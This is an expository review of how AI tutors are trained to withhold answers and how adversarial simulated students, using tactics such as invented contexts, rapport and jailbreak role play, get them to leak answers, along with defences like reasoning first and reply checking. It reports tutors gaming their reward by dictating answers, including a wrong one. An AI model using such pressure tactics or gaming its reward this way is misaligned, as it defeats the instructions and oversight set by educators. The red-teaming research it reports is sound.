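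Telling was the rarest type of move, but teachers used it more as the dialogues went on and students got stuck. The teachers judged that they had cleared up the mistake in about 89% of dialogues, including about 14% in which they revealed most of the answer. A model that imitates these teachers therefore also learns from some examples of telling. Telling a stuck student may be good teaching, but the model could also learn to give the answer to any student who stays stuck long enough.

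When prompted to act as a teacher, the 2023 version of ChatGPT revealed the solution 66% of the time. Smaller models fine-tuned on the MathDial dialogues did so less often, and the simulated students they tutored solved about as many problems as ChatGPT's did.

In *SocraticLM*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 instead of human teachers. It played a teacher, a student and a "dean", who checks the teacher's messages and can rewrite them before the student sees them. In one example, Julie read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and the student has to work out how many she read today. The teacher's draft asks for 12 times 2, which leaves the student only the arithmetic. The dean changes the question to how many pages Julie read today.

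This method produced 35,000 dialogues, about 12 times as many as MathDial, but their quality depends on how well GPT-4 can recognise good teaching.

Other developers have used records of real students. *TeachLM* (2025) draws on more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions in which human tutors helped students with projects. Wang et al. (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, started with 10,512 questions that Chinese pupils aged 8 to 12 had asked a science chatbot. After filtering, they had 797 training dialogues, about half of them synthetic.

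Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at mathematics. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 14,000 examples from tutoring conversations that automatic judges had approved. Its score fell from 86.8% to 79.5% on a test of school word problems and from 75.4% to 66.0% on harder problems. The drop matters because a tutor has to notice when a student's step is wrong.

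### Preference training

In preference training, developers show the model two replies to the same message, or two whole conversations about the same problem. They adjust the model to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this includes examples of what not to do, such as stating the answer.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that earlier work decided which reply was better using either costly human judgements, as Google did for LearnLM, or a larger model such as GPT-4.

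The researchers also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 36,000 pairs of conversations. This version gave away the solution in 35.6% of test conversations, and the fine-tuned version did so in 36.0%. The original Qwen2.5-7B, given only a prompt, did so in 29.3%, so neither kind of training made it better at withholding answers. The paper describes such trained models as leaking less, which is true compared with some larger models.

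One possible reason is that both versions learned from a fixed set of conversations. A model's messages change during training, but the set has no student replies to the new messages.

### Reinforcement learning against a simulated student

Reinforcement learning lets the tutor learn from its own conversations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used it to train another version of Qwen2.5-7B, and later work calls their method TutorRL. The student is another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which solves about a quarter of the problems without help. Training repeats four steps.

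1. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations about the same problem, each with up to 16 messages. The tutor's prompt forbids it to reveal the answer.
2. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem eight times. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate.
3. A third language model judges whether the tutor gave away too much and whether its messages were brief and natural. It makes each judgement twice, and the conversation counts as approved only if all four judgements are favourable.
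4. A program gives each conversation a reward and compares it with the average of the eight. It then adjusts the tutor so that messages from the better conversations become more likely.

Leaving aside some small adjustments for format and length, the reward is:

reward = solve rate + (approval − 1) × λ

Approval is 1 for an approved conversation and 0 otherwise, and λ is a penalty the developers choose. A conversation's reward is its solve rate, minus λ if it is rejected.

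Suppose good hints lead the student to the right answer in six of the eight attempts, so the reward is 0.75. If the tutor states the answer instead, the student can copy it every time, and the reward is 1 minus the penalty λ. Stating the answer is therefore better than hinting when there is no penalty, but worse when the penalty is 0.5, which lowers the reward from 1 to 0.5.

In this example, telling the student the answer no longer earns more reward than hinting once λ is above 0.25. On a harder problem, where hints produce only two correct attempts out of eight, telling earns more until λ is above 0.75. A penalty large enough to discourage telling on an easy problem can therefore be too small on a hard one.

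### The trade-off between student success and leakage

The researchers trained tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems, using a different model to judge leaks. The table gives the increase in the student's solve rate, in percentage points, and the leakage rate.

| Tutor | Increase in solve rate | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
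| TutorRL, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, training tripled the leakage rate, although the prompt still included an instruction not to reveal the answer. Larger penalties generally reduced both leakage and the student's success. Developers can therefore adjust the penalty to balance low leakage against student success, and at about $400 per training run they can afford to try several values.

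The penalty controls leaking only imprecisely, though. The tutor with a penalty of 1 leaked more than the one with 0.75, which suggests that results vary between training runs. Once the penalty reaches 1, a rejected conversation can never earn a higher reward than an approved one, yet two of these tutors still leaked in 15% to 18% of conversations. The judge used in training may have missed leaks that the test judge caught. Training may also have been too short to eliminate leaking, since each run covered only about a fifth of the training problems.

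LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, leaked answers the least but barely improved the student's solve rate. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe it as trained on a mixture of synthetic and human data. They suggest that it may avoid leaks so strictly that it fails to help students who need more direct guidance.

The comparison favours TutorRL because it had trained with this same simulated student and LearnLM had not. LearnLM's low score with one simulated student is weak evidence that it teaches people badly, especially given its good results in the supervised trial with British students.

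### Why telling the answer raises the reward

TutorRL tests the student on the problem just discussed, with the whole conversation still visible. If the tutor has said that the bus fare is 1,708 cents, the student only has to repeat the number. Rewarding the tutor for the solve rate therefore also rewards it for giving away the answer, and the penalty has to offset this.

The increases in the table come from the same kind of test, so some of them reflect copying. The tutor's 36.2-point gain without a penalty doesn't show that its student learned more than the others. Withholding answers may reduce learning less than the table suggests, because part of what the student loses is the chance to copy.

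The judges' instructions cover leaks and style but not whether the tutor's mathematics is correct. In one of the paper's examples, someone presses the square-root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The number they entered was therefore 81, and the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor tells the student that the answer is 81, adds "we're not giving the answer away", and asks for the answer again. The student says 81, and the tutor congratulates the student. The paper presents this as an example of good guidance, even though the tutor gave away an answer and that answer was wrong.

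### EDUARDO's test on a new problem

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), two of whom had also worked on TutorRL, redesigned the test in *The Assistance Dilemma*. Their method, EDUARDO, uses the same student model but tests it on a new problem that has to be solved the same way. For example, after a conversation about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the student has to find the sum for 34,034.

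The program also replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)" before the test. The student can still see its own messages, so the tutor can raise the score only by getting the student to write something useful.

The reward starts from the student's solve rate on the new problem before and after the conversation:

gain = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If the rate rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the gain is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5, meaning the student made half of the possible improvement. If the rate falls, the program uses the plain difference, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 gives −0.1.

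The program then reduces positive gains if the tutor's messages or its private reasoning are too long. It doesn't penalize messages of up to 150 tokens (words or parts of words), but if every message had 300 tokens, it would reduce a gain of 0.5 to 0.25.

The conversation must also meet two conditions: everything the tutor says must be correct, and the tutor must not give away the solution. If a conversation fails either condition, its reward is −0.2, however much the student improved.

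TutorRL subtracts the penalty from the solve rate, so a large enough improvement can make up for a leak, whereas EDUARDO replaces the gain with the penalty, so a tutor that leaks gets no credit for improvement. With EDUARDO, developers also don't need to balance gain and penalty separately for each model. Macina and colleagues used the same settings for models of four sizes, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

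EDUARDO counts a tutor as handing over the solution if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, even in a question. Macina and colleagues found that a TutorRL tutor handed over the solution in 83% of conversations. The original researchers had found no more than 25.1% for any version trained with a penalty. EDUARDO's stricter rule probably explains much of the difference.

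### What happened without the two conditions

The new test could make the conditions unnecessary, because the student can't copy a hidden answer to a different problem. To check, Macina and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the smallest model.

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter tutor | Average gain | Handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
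| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tested on the original problem, not a new one | 0.23 | 47% |

Without the conditions, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, but the student's gain hardly changed. Giving away the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either. Training changes a tutor's behaviour only when one way of acting earns more reward than another, and withholding the solution earned more than giving it away only when the conditions were in place.

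Telling the student the answer could still produce a gain through the student's own messages. Suppose the tutor explains the whole bus problem, and the student replies, "So I do 3 × 54 plus 2 × 41, then times 7." The program hides the tutor's explanation but not the student's reply, which the student can then use as a solved example for a different bus problem. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state an answer and ask the student to repeat it. The correctness condition now also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should write.

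The simulated student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it, so this reward doesn't distinguish teaching from giving the answer. A person who only copied might gain less, because they would have to remember the solution, while the simulated student can still read its earlier messages.

The comparison is also limited to one training run per version and one model size. Macina and colleagues tried a version in which the tutor's words stayed visible, too, but considered its results unreliable because over a quarter of the tutor's messages were empty.

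### Trained tutors and prompted models

Even with both conditions, the smallest EDUARDO tutor handed over the solution in 31% of conversations. The largest did so in 9%, the same as before training. Two of Google's general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, did so in 5% and 7% with only a prompt. Training cut the rate from 98% to 32% for one 14-billion-parameter model. But a developer who only wants a low leakage rate with a cooperative student may do as well with a strong general model and a good prompt.

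Training seems more useful when the prompt says little about how to teach. On a separate set of tutoring conversations with a plain prompt, the share of the largest model's moves that supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2% after training, while requests for the student to justify something rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. Giving the untrained model the test's marking criteria raised its scaffolding score from 0.60 to 0.90, but the trained model scored 0.96 without them.

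Training also made the tutor stop giving students independent work, presumably because each training conversation covered only one problem. The tutor could therefore never earn a reward for assigning practice that would help with later problems.

### PEARL's eight-part reward

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on 193,000 examples of another model's tutoring, then trains it with reinforcement learning. The tutor is rewarded for eight things, including accuracy, emotional support and not leaking the answer. If it doesn't complete the lesson, it gets no credit for any of them, so it can't earn a reward just by refusing to help.

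An outside model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored how well the tutor avoided leaking answers. The score rose from 41.1 before training to 76.5 after it. In blind comparisons of conversations, experienced teachers also tended to prefer the trained tutor to the original.

However, they tended to prefer GPT-5.1 to PEARL, even though GPT-5.1 scored only 51.6 for avoiding leaks. This is a reason not to choose a tutor by its leakage rate alone.

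Fine-tuning helped here, unlike in the TutorRL experiment. PEARL's own reward model scored leak avoidance at 63.8 before fine-tuning, about 76 after it, and 89.3 after the later training. The TutorRL researchers had fine-tuned their model on its own approved conversations, whereas Chang and colleagues used conversations from a stronger model. That may explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different models and measures.

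### Whether the simulated students tried to get the answer

None of the five main methods seems to have included a student who was trying to extract the answer. The table describes the student each tutor learned from.

| Method | Simulated student | Role includes trying to extract the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Starts with a wrong solution and has a common misconception about algebra | No |
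| SocraticLM | One of six types, five with a weakness such as poor calculation, and one strong in everything | No |
| TutorRL | Has instructions to let the teacher guide it and to collaborate | No |
| EDUARDO | Has nearly the same instructions, with no personality to act out | No |
| PEARL | Varies in knowledge, perseverance and attention | Not among the behaviours reported |

Students in these roles could still ask for the answer. One SocraticLM type, for instance, has little desire to learn and might sometimes do so. But none of the researchers designed a student to keep asking, invent a pretext or pretend to have permission.

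TutorRL and EDUARDO come close to ruling this out. Both tell the simulated student that it will take a test and that "it is best if you collaborate with the teacher." Macina and colleagues wanted a student that made real mistakes instead of acting confused. This is a sensible way to train a tutor to diagnose errors, but a poor way to train one to deal with students who want to finish their homework, because the simulated student has no homework.

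PEARL's student is less cooperative. In a sample of conversations, the student asked for help or clarification in 11.1% of its replies, showed frustration or disengagement in 2.9%, and was inattentive or off topic in 1.6%. But under PEARL's scoring rules, a direct explanation may be appropriate when a student explicitly requests one. This can help students who are stuck, but it could teach the tutor to give in when asked.

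Records of real students don't necessarily solve the problem. In Wang et al.'s data, the chatbot gave pupils an answer before they asked any follow-up questions, so they had little reason to press for an answer. The students in *TeachLM* were working on projects, which often have no single answer to extract.

These tutors have therefore learned mainly not to volunteer an answer. A tutor with a strong habit of asking questions might keep asking them when a student insists on the answer, but the reward in training never depended on whether it did.

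The obvious remedy is to train the tutor on conversations with adversarial students, who try to get the answer. Zhao and colleagues have already fine-tuned a model to play such a student and test how well tutors withhold answers. Developers would also need to keep conversations with students who are really stuck, or the tutor could learn to refuse everyone.

The choice of simulated student can affect the finished tutor. In a small chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) compared two tutors. One was trained on feedback from a model that had learned to behave like typical students, and the other on feedback from GPT-5.4, which had only been prompted to play a student. People rated the first tutor higher on all three measures. The experiment wasn't about withholding answers, but it suggests that prompting a model to act like a student may not be enough.

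## How well chatbot tutors hold out when pressed for the answer

Tutors built to withhold answers have mostly been trained with students who were willing to be taught. In a study presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested three such tutors, and several general models, with simulated students who wanted only the answer. Against the most effective of these students, the trained tutor TutorRL-7B gave away the answer in 83% of conversations, compared with 82% for the model it was built from.

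### The test

The researchers chose 240 school word problems, 60 at each of four difficulty levels based on how often a small language model could solve them. Each tutor received the problem and its correct answer, with instructions to guide the student and never reveal the answer. The instructions also warned that the student would beg, mislead and pretend to be stuck. Many course chatbots get no such warning, so in this respect the test may have been easier for the tutors than real use.

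Each conversation ended when the tutor or the student stated the final answer, and it counted as a leak if the tutor stated it first. Intermediate steps didn't count as leaks, and counting them would give higher leak rates. The researchers ran most tests three times and averaged the results.

Three of the tutors were general models that were only prompted to tutor: Llama-8B, from Meta, and Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B, from Alibaba. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The other three, TutorRL-7B, MathDial-SFT and SocraticLM, had been trained to teach. TutorRL started out as Qwen-7B, so the test included the same model before and after training.

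### Six kinds of pressure

The researchers wrote messages by hand to apply six kinds of pressure. The table shows the share of conversations in which a tutor leaked the answer, averaged across the six tutors.

| Kind of pressure | What the student does | Average leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented context | Makes up circumstances in which the tutor seems to need to give the answer | 74% |
| Rapport | Uses praise, trust or friendliness | 67% |
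| Reframed request | Presents the answer as a reasonable part of the lesson | 66% |
| Deliberate wrong answer | Gives a wrong answer so that the tutor will correct it | 64% |
| Direct demand | Insists on the answer | 50% |
| Emotional pressure | Expresses distress or warns of bad consequences | 47% |

Tutors differed widely in how they handled direct demands. Qwen-32B leaked the answer in 6% of these conversations and Llama-8B in 11%, while the other four leaked it in 58% to 80%. But when the student invented a context, Qwen-32B leaked the answer in 71% of conversations and Llama-8B in 51%. A developer who tested Qwen-32B only by demanding the answer would therefore wrongly conclude that it rarely leaks answers.

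One plausible reason is that a student who demands the answer directly is requesting exactly what the prompt forbids. A student who invents a context also provides a reason why the rule might not apply, or why breaking it would be good teaching.

Persuasion also worked faster. Tutors that gave away the answer did so after an average of 5.13 turns when the student invented a context and 9.70 when the student used emotional pressure. A turn is one message from the student and the tutor's reply.

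The researchers also had a language model write the messages, 20 for each problem and kind of pressure. These generally worked less well than the handwritten ones. Qwen-32B's overall leakage rate, for example, fell from 46% to 23%. The exception was Llama-8B, whose rate rose from 40% to 52%.

### Simulated students who solved the problem themselves

Messages written in advance don't change in response to the tutor's replies. A real student can read a hint, object to it and try something else, so the researchers also had Qwen-7B play the student. In the simplest version, they prompted the model to get the answer out of the tutor.

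The simulated student often solved the problem instead of pressing for the answer. With Qwen-32B as the tutor, the student followed the hints and stated the answer itself in 75% of conversations, while the tutor leaked it in 4%. The leakage rate is low partly because a conversation ended once the student solved the problem, which gave the tutor no further chance to leak. Among the remaining conversations, the tutor leaked in 4 out of every 25, or 16%. Even that rate is probably too low for a determined student, since the simulated student often cooperated in those conversations too.

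The simulated student solved easy problems more often than hard ones. With Qwen-7B as the tutor, the student stated the answer in 78% of conversations about the easiest problems and 47% of those about the hardest. A tutor could therefore appear to withhold answers well simply because the student found the problems easy. According to the paper's formal description, the student's prompt included the correct answer, so the student may sometimes have repeated it without working it out. However, the student stated the answer less often when problems were harder, which suggests that it often did work it out.

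Even after the researchers showed the simulated student examples of all six kinds of pressure, it still asked for step-by-step hints and solved parts of the problem, though it mostly invented contexts and reframed its requests. Language models are trained to solve problems, and a prompt to avoid the work may be no more reliable at overriding that training than a prompt to withhold answers.

The researchers tried three ways to make the student more determined. First, they had it reason about its tactics before each message. Second, they added one model to check whether the student's message contained the answer and another to rewrite the message if it did. Third, they fine-tuned the student on conversations about 1,000 other problems, in which the student's messages were handwritten and the kind of pressure changed at random from turn to turn.

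The table shows how often each student stated the answer and how often the tutor leaked it.

| Source of the student's messages | Student stated answer to Qwen-7B | Qwen-7B leaked | Student stated answer to Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten in advance | 0% | 75% | 0% | 46% |
| Prompted model | 61% | 14% | 75% | 4% |
| Prompted model that reasons first | 45% | 25% | 63% | 9% |
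| Prompted model with a team | 27% | 48% | 56% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 82% | 3% | 70% |

Qwen-32B was given the same instructions in every test, yet the rate at which it leaked answers ranged from 4% to 70%. A low rate therefore means little unless the simulated student was really trying to get the answer.

The fine-tuned student, called the adversarial student below, was more effective against Qwen-32B than the handwritten messages it had learned from, possibly because it could respond to what the tutor had just said. Persuasion again made much of the difference. A version trained only on invented contexts, rapport and reframed requests got Qwen-32B to leak the answer in 74% of conversations, compared with 24% for a version trained only on direct demands, emotional pressure and deliberate wrong answers.

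### Trained tutors against the adversarial student

The table shows how the six tutors did against the adversarial student. The averages in the last column include only the conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer.

| Tutor | Leakage rate | Average turns before the leak |
|---|---|---|
| TutorRL-7B | 83% | 8.65 |
| Qwen-7B (TutorRL before training) | 82% | 6.30 |
| MathDial-SFT | 70% | 6.10 |
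| SocraticLM | 70% | 2.61 |
| Qwen-32B | 70% | 10.78 |
| Llama-8B | 34% | 10.69 |

TutorRL's training did not make it leak answers less often than Qwen-7B. With the adversarial student, the two differed by one percentage point, which is no larger than the usual variation between runs. Tests without that student gave a similar result. Both tutors leaked in 75% of conversations with the handwritten messages, and with the simplest prompted student, TutorRL leaked in 17% and Qwen-7B in 14%.

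The training delayed the point at which TutorRL gave away the answer by a little over two turns with the adversarial student and by similar amounts with the others. This delay could help in practice because students get bored. In Kobler and colleagues' biochemistry course, conversations with the two guiding chatbots averaged only 9.0 and 14.5 messages. TutorRL gave away the answer after an average of about 17 messages, counting messages from both sides. If the course averages also count both sides, many of those students would have stopped before getting the answer from TutorRL. But a student who has homework due and knows that persistence works could easily continue for longer.

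The delay also makes the leakage rate depend on how long the researchers let a conversation run. If they had stopped every conversation after five turns, TutorRL would probably have looked much better than Qwen-7B.

TutorRL most likely got this result because it had trained only with a cooperative student. The much lower leakage rates that its developers measured may be accurate for such students, but they are weak evidence of how it responds to a student who keeps pushing.

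MathDial-SFT and SocraticLM leaked somewhat less often than TutorRL, but the study doesn't compare either with its own starting model, so their training may not be the reason. SocraticLM also leaked very early. The simplest prompted student put little pressure on its tutors but still got answers from SocraticLM in 34% of conversations and from MathDial-SFT in 40%, compared with 4% to 14% for the three general models.

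The starting model seems to have mattered more than TutorRL's training. Llama-8B gave away the answer in 34% of conversations and Qwen-7B in 82%, although the two are about the same size and had the same instructions. A developer limited to small models might gain more by trying several than by training the first one.

Results from *SHAPE*, the benchmark of linear algebra problems, also suggest that training can work well until a student applies pressure. EduChat-32B is a tutoring model built from Alibaba's Qwen3. Without pressure, it withheld answers from 89% of simulated students who had gaps in their knowledge, compared with 63% for the general model Qwen3-32B. When the request included a role play designed to get the answer, the rates fell to 6% and 2%. This kind of training wasn't reliable even without pressure, since the smaller EduChat-8B then withheld answers from only 22% of students.

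### GPT-5 and other large models

A larger model is not necessarily better at withholding answers. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen-72B, which leaked the answer in 80% of conversations with the adversarial student, compared with 70% for Qwen-32B.

GPT-5 did far better, with a leakage rate of 4.58% when given only a prompt. This is probably the share of conversations in a single run, since there were 240 problems and 11 out of 240 is 4.58%. The paper describes it as a share of responses, which would be hard to compare with the other tutors' rates because a tutor gives many responses in a conversation. If it is a share of conversations, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 8%, and GPT-5 was clearly better than any of the smaller models.

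GPT-5 sometimes gave hints that were nearly answers. In one conversation, it told the student that the answer was a whole number in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11, which leaves only 10 if both ends are excluded. The researchers didn't count this as a leak because GPT-5 hadn't stated the answer, but the hint would have satisfied a student who wanted only the answer.

The researchers attribute GPT-5's result to more reliable instruction-following. The adversarial student may also have been poorly suited to persuading GPT-5, since it was a small Qwen model that had learned from a fixed set of handwritten messages. It did better than those messages against both Qwen tutors but slightly worse against Llama-8B (34% versus 40%). It may therefore work best on models similar to itself, but too few tutors were tested to be sure.

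In *SHAPE*, GPT-5 also resisted pressure better than most models, although the role play sometimes worked on it. The other jailbreak, which told the tutor to ignore its instructions and answer directly, had almost no effect. GPT-5 still withheld answers from 90% of students with gaps in their knowledge, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its resistance wasn't typical of the large commercial models of 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

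### Students who are not simulated

Zhao and colleagues' study used only simulated students, whose differences from real ones could bias the results in either direction. The adversarial student doesn't get tired, feel embarrassed about lying or run out of time, so it will send a fifteenth message as readily as the first. Most people probably wouldn't, which suggests that the tutors would leak answers less often in a real course.

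However, people can invent tactics that the researchers didn't include and share what works with classmates, as students did with ways of gaming older tutoring systems. The 83% leakage rate is therefore best understood as a measure of how TutorRL responds to sustained pressure, and it doesn't predict how many students would get the answer.

### Multiple-choice questions and programming

The adversarial student learned only from mathematics problems, but it was just as effective on other subjects once the researchers adapted its prompt. With Qwen-7B as the tutor, it got the answer in 88% of conversations about multiple-choice questions in philosophy, law, economics and health, and in 88% of those about programming tasks.

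The student hardly needed to be adversarial to get programming solutions. The researchers counted a leak if code from the tutor's reply passed the task's official tests. The simplest prompted student got such code in 76% of conversations, but got the answers to the mathematics problems from the same tutor in only 14%.

The conversations suggest why. The tutor often began with guiding questions, moved on to an outline in pseudocode, then wrote short pieces of the program and finally joined them into a complete solution. Because each reply added only a little, the tutor may never have faced a clear choice between helping and giving the answer. In mathematics, by contrast, it can explain a great deal without giving the final number.

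Several studies of students' chatbot use took place in programming courses, where a prompt that tells the tutor never to state the answer is probably too vague. A limit on how much code the tutor may write might be easier to enforce, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

### Reasoning first and checking replies

Zhao and colleagues tried two defences that leave the model unchanged. In one, the tutor first writes out how it could help without revealing the answer, then writes its reply. In the other, a judge model checks whether each reply reveals the answer, and if it does, another step rewrites the reply before the student sees it.

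The table gives leakage rates with the adversarial student. The problems are mathematics problems unless the table says otherwise.

| Tutor | Prompt only | Reasons first | Replies checked and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen-7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen-32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen-72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen-7B, multiple choice | 88% | 10% | 61% |
| Qwen-7B, programming | 88% | 41% | Not reported |

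Both defences worked very well for three of the four models. Having the model reason before replying cut Qwen-32B's leakage rate from 70% to 3%, a much larger improvement than TutorRL's training produced in Qwen-7B. This defence needs only a change to the prompt and some extra text from the same model. GPT-5 can reason before it replies without such a prompt, which may partly explain its low leakage rate.

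Qwen-7B benefited less from the defences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these depend on how well a model can reason about its reply and remove the answer from it. The check fails if the judge detects 1,708 in a reply but the rewritten version still contains it.

The results for checking replies may be too favourable. In the paper's notation, the same judge checks the replies and decides whether the tutor leaked the answer, so a leak it can't recognise would pass the check and go uncounted. A separate judge, or a person, might find more leaks. The results for reasoning first are less affected because the judge doesn't help write the replies, although it could still miss some leaks.

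Neither defence seems to have made the adversarial student willing to learn. When Qwen-32B reasoned first, the tutor gave away the answer in 3% of conversations and the student stated it in 4%, so in about 93% neither did. A real student in that position would probably give up, ask a friend or open another chatbot.

The study also didn't measure the quality of the hints. A tutor that replied "keep trying" to every message would have a leakage rate of zero. In a preregistered test by Kadir that has not been peer reviewed, an external check that replaced the replies it rejected with standard ones lowered helpfulness by about 0.19 points on a scale from 1 to 2.

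Zhao and colleagues report these defences only for general models. TutorRL might do much better if it reasoned before each reply, and this would be a natural next test. Its training teaches it how to guide a student, which seems to be a different problem from making it consider the rule again before every reply.

### Training against emotional pressure

Another approach is to include pressure in the training data. *CoDAE* (Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues, 2025) started with homework conversations between real students and a tutor based on GPT-4. Many of the students' messages were very short, such as "ok" or "i don't know", and the tutor often just gave them the next step. The researchers had a larger model rewrite the tutor's side as guidance, which produced 2,901 training examples.

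The researchers then added messages in which students demanded the answer, repeatedly said they didn't know, or made emotional threats, and wrote a suitable reply to each by hand. Training methods that use only cooperative students leave out such messages. This tutor does learn from them, but only as fixed examples, so during training it never has to deal with a student who responds to its refusal.

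Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on different versions of the data. They measured how often each model gave the final answer in response to 1,000 ordinary tutoring messages, and how well it resisted adversarial messages. A resistance score of 1.00 means the model resisted all the adversarial messages.

| Model | Gave the answer, before training | After training with threats | After training with threats and "I don't know" | Resistance before | Resistance after training with threats |
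|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 27% | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 29% | 28% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| InternLM3-8B | 33% | 34% | 32% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 10% | 6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper's results don't support the claim in its introduction that training made the models significantly more resistant to attacks. All four models had perfect resistance scores before training, so none could improve, and InternLM's score fell by a third. The fullest version of the training slightly reduced how often Qwen and Gemma gave away answers, but raised the rate from 19% to 51% for Llama.

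The perfect scores don't show that these models would resist a determined student. For their adversarial test, Yuan and colleagues used single messages from a general benchmark of attempts to make chatbots misbehave. Zhao and colleagues tested the same Qwen and Llama models with repeated requests for the answer to a particular problem, and both often leaked it.

Emotional pressure may also be the wrong priority for training. It was the least effective of the six kinds of pressure Zhao and colleagues tested, and invented contexts were the most effective. Training examples in which a student politely makes up a good reason for needing the answer might be more useful, but they would be harder to write well because the tutor would have to keep helping students whose reasons are true.

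### Requests for help with cheating

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EduGuardBench*, tested 14 models for a related weakness, using 801 prompts. Each prompt told the model to play a teacher and included a request from a student. The teacher held a well-meaning but mistaken belief that seemed to justify granting the request. Some requests were for help with academic misconduct, such as writing a student's essay or making up data, and others concerned dangerous or illegal subjects.

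Models gave substantial help with 27.0% (Claude 3.7) to 81.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the requests. These are not leakage rates, because the test doesn't involve an answer that the tutor should withhold while it teaches. A student also can't normally write the instructions that tell a course chatbot what its teacher believes, so the results are more relevant to a school that writes careless instructions, or to a student who sets up their own "teacher" on a general chatbot.

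As in Zhao and colleagues' study, larger models weren't consistently safer. In one version of the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model helped with 60.4% of the requests, the 32-billion-parameter model with 75.2% and the 235-billion-parameter model with 70.0%. EduChat, the only model in the test trained for education, also helped with 70.0%, which put it among the five least safe.

Jiang and colleagues also found that safer models more often gave an "educational refusal," which explains why the request is wrong and may suggest an honest alternative. Claude 3.7 did this in response to 64.5% of all requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 14.5%. But safer models score higher on this measure partly because they refuse more requests. Educational refusals made up about 89% of Claude 3.7's refusals and about 80% of DeepSeek-V3's, and some of the riskiest models gave no other kind. GLM-Z1-9B, for example,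 helped with 79.0% of requests and gave an educational refusal to all the rest.

The exact figures may not be reliable. DeepSeek-V3 judged all the replies, including its own, although its judgments agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 200 (a kappa of 0.88). The paper is also inconsistent in places. A figure caption lists Qwen2.5-72B as the safest model, with a rate of 17.2%, but the results table lists its rate as 56.2%. The main text describes academic misconduct as the area where models were most vulnerable, but an appendix analysis found no significant difference between areas.
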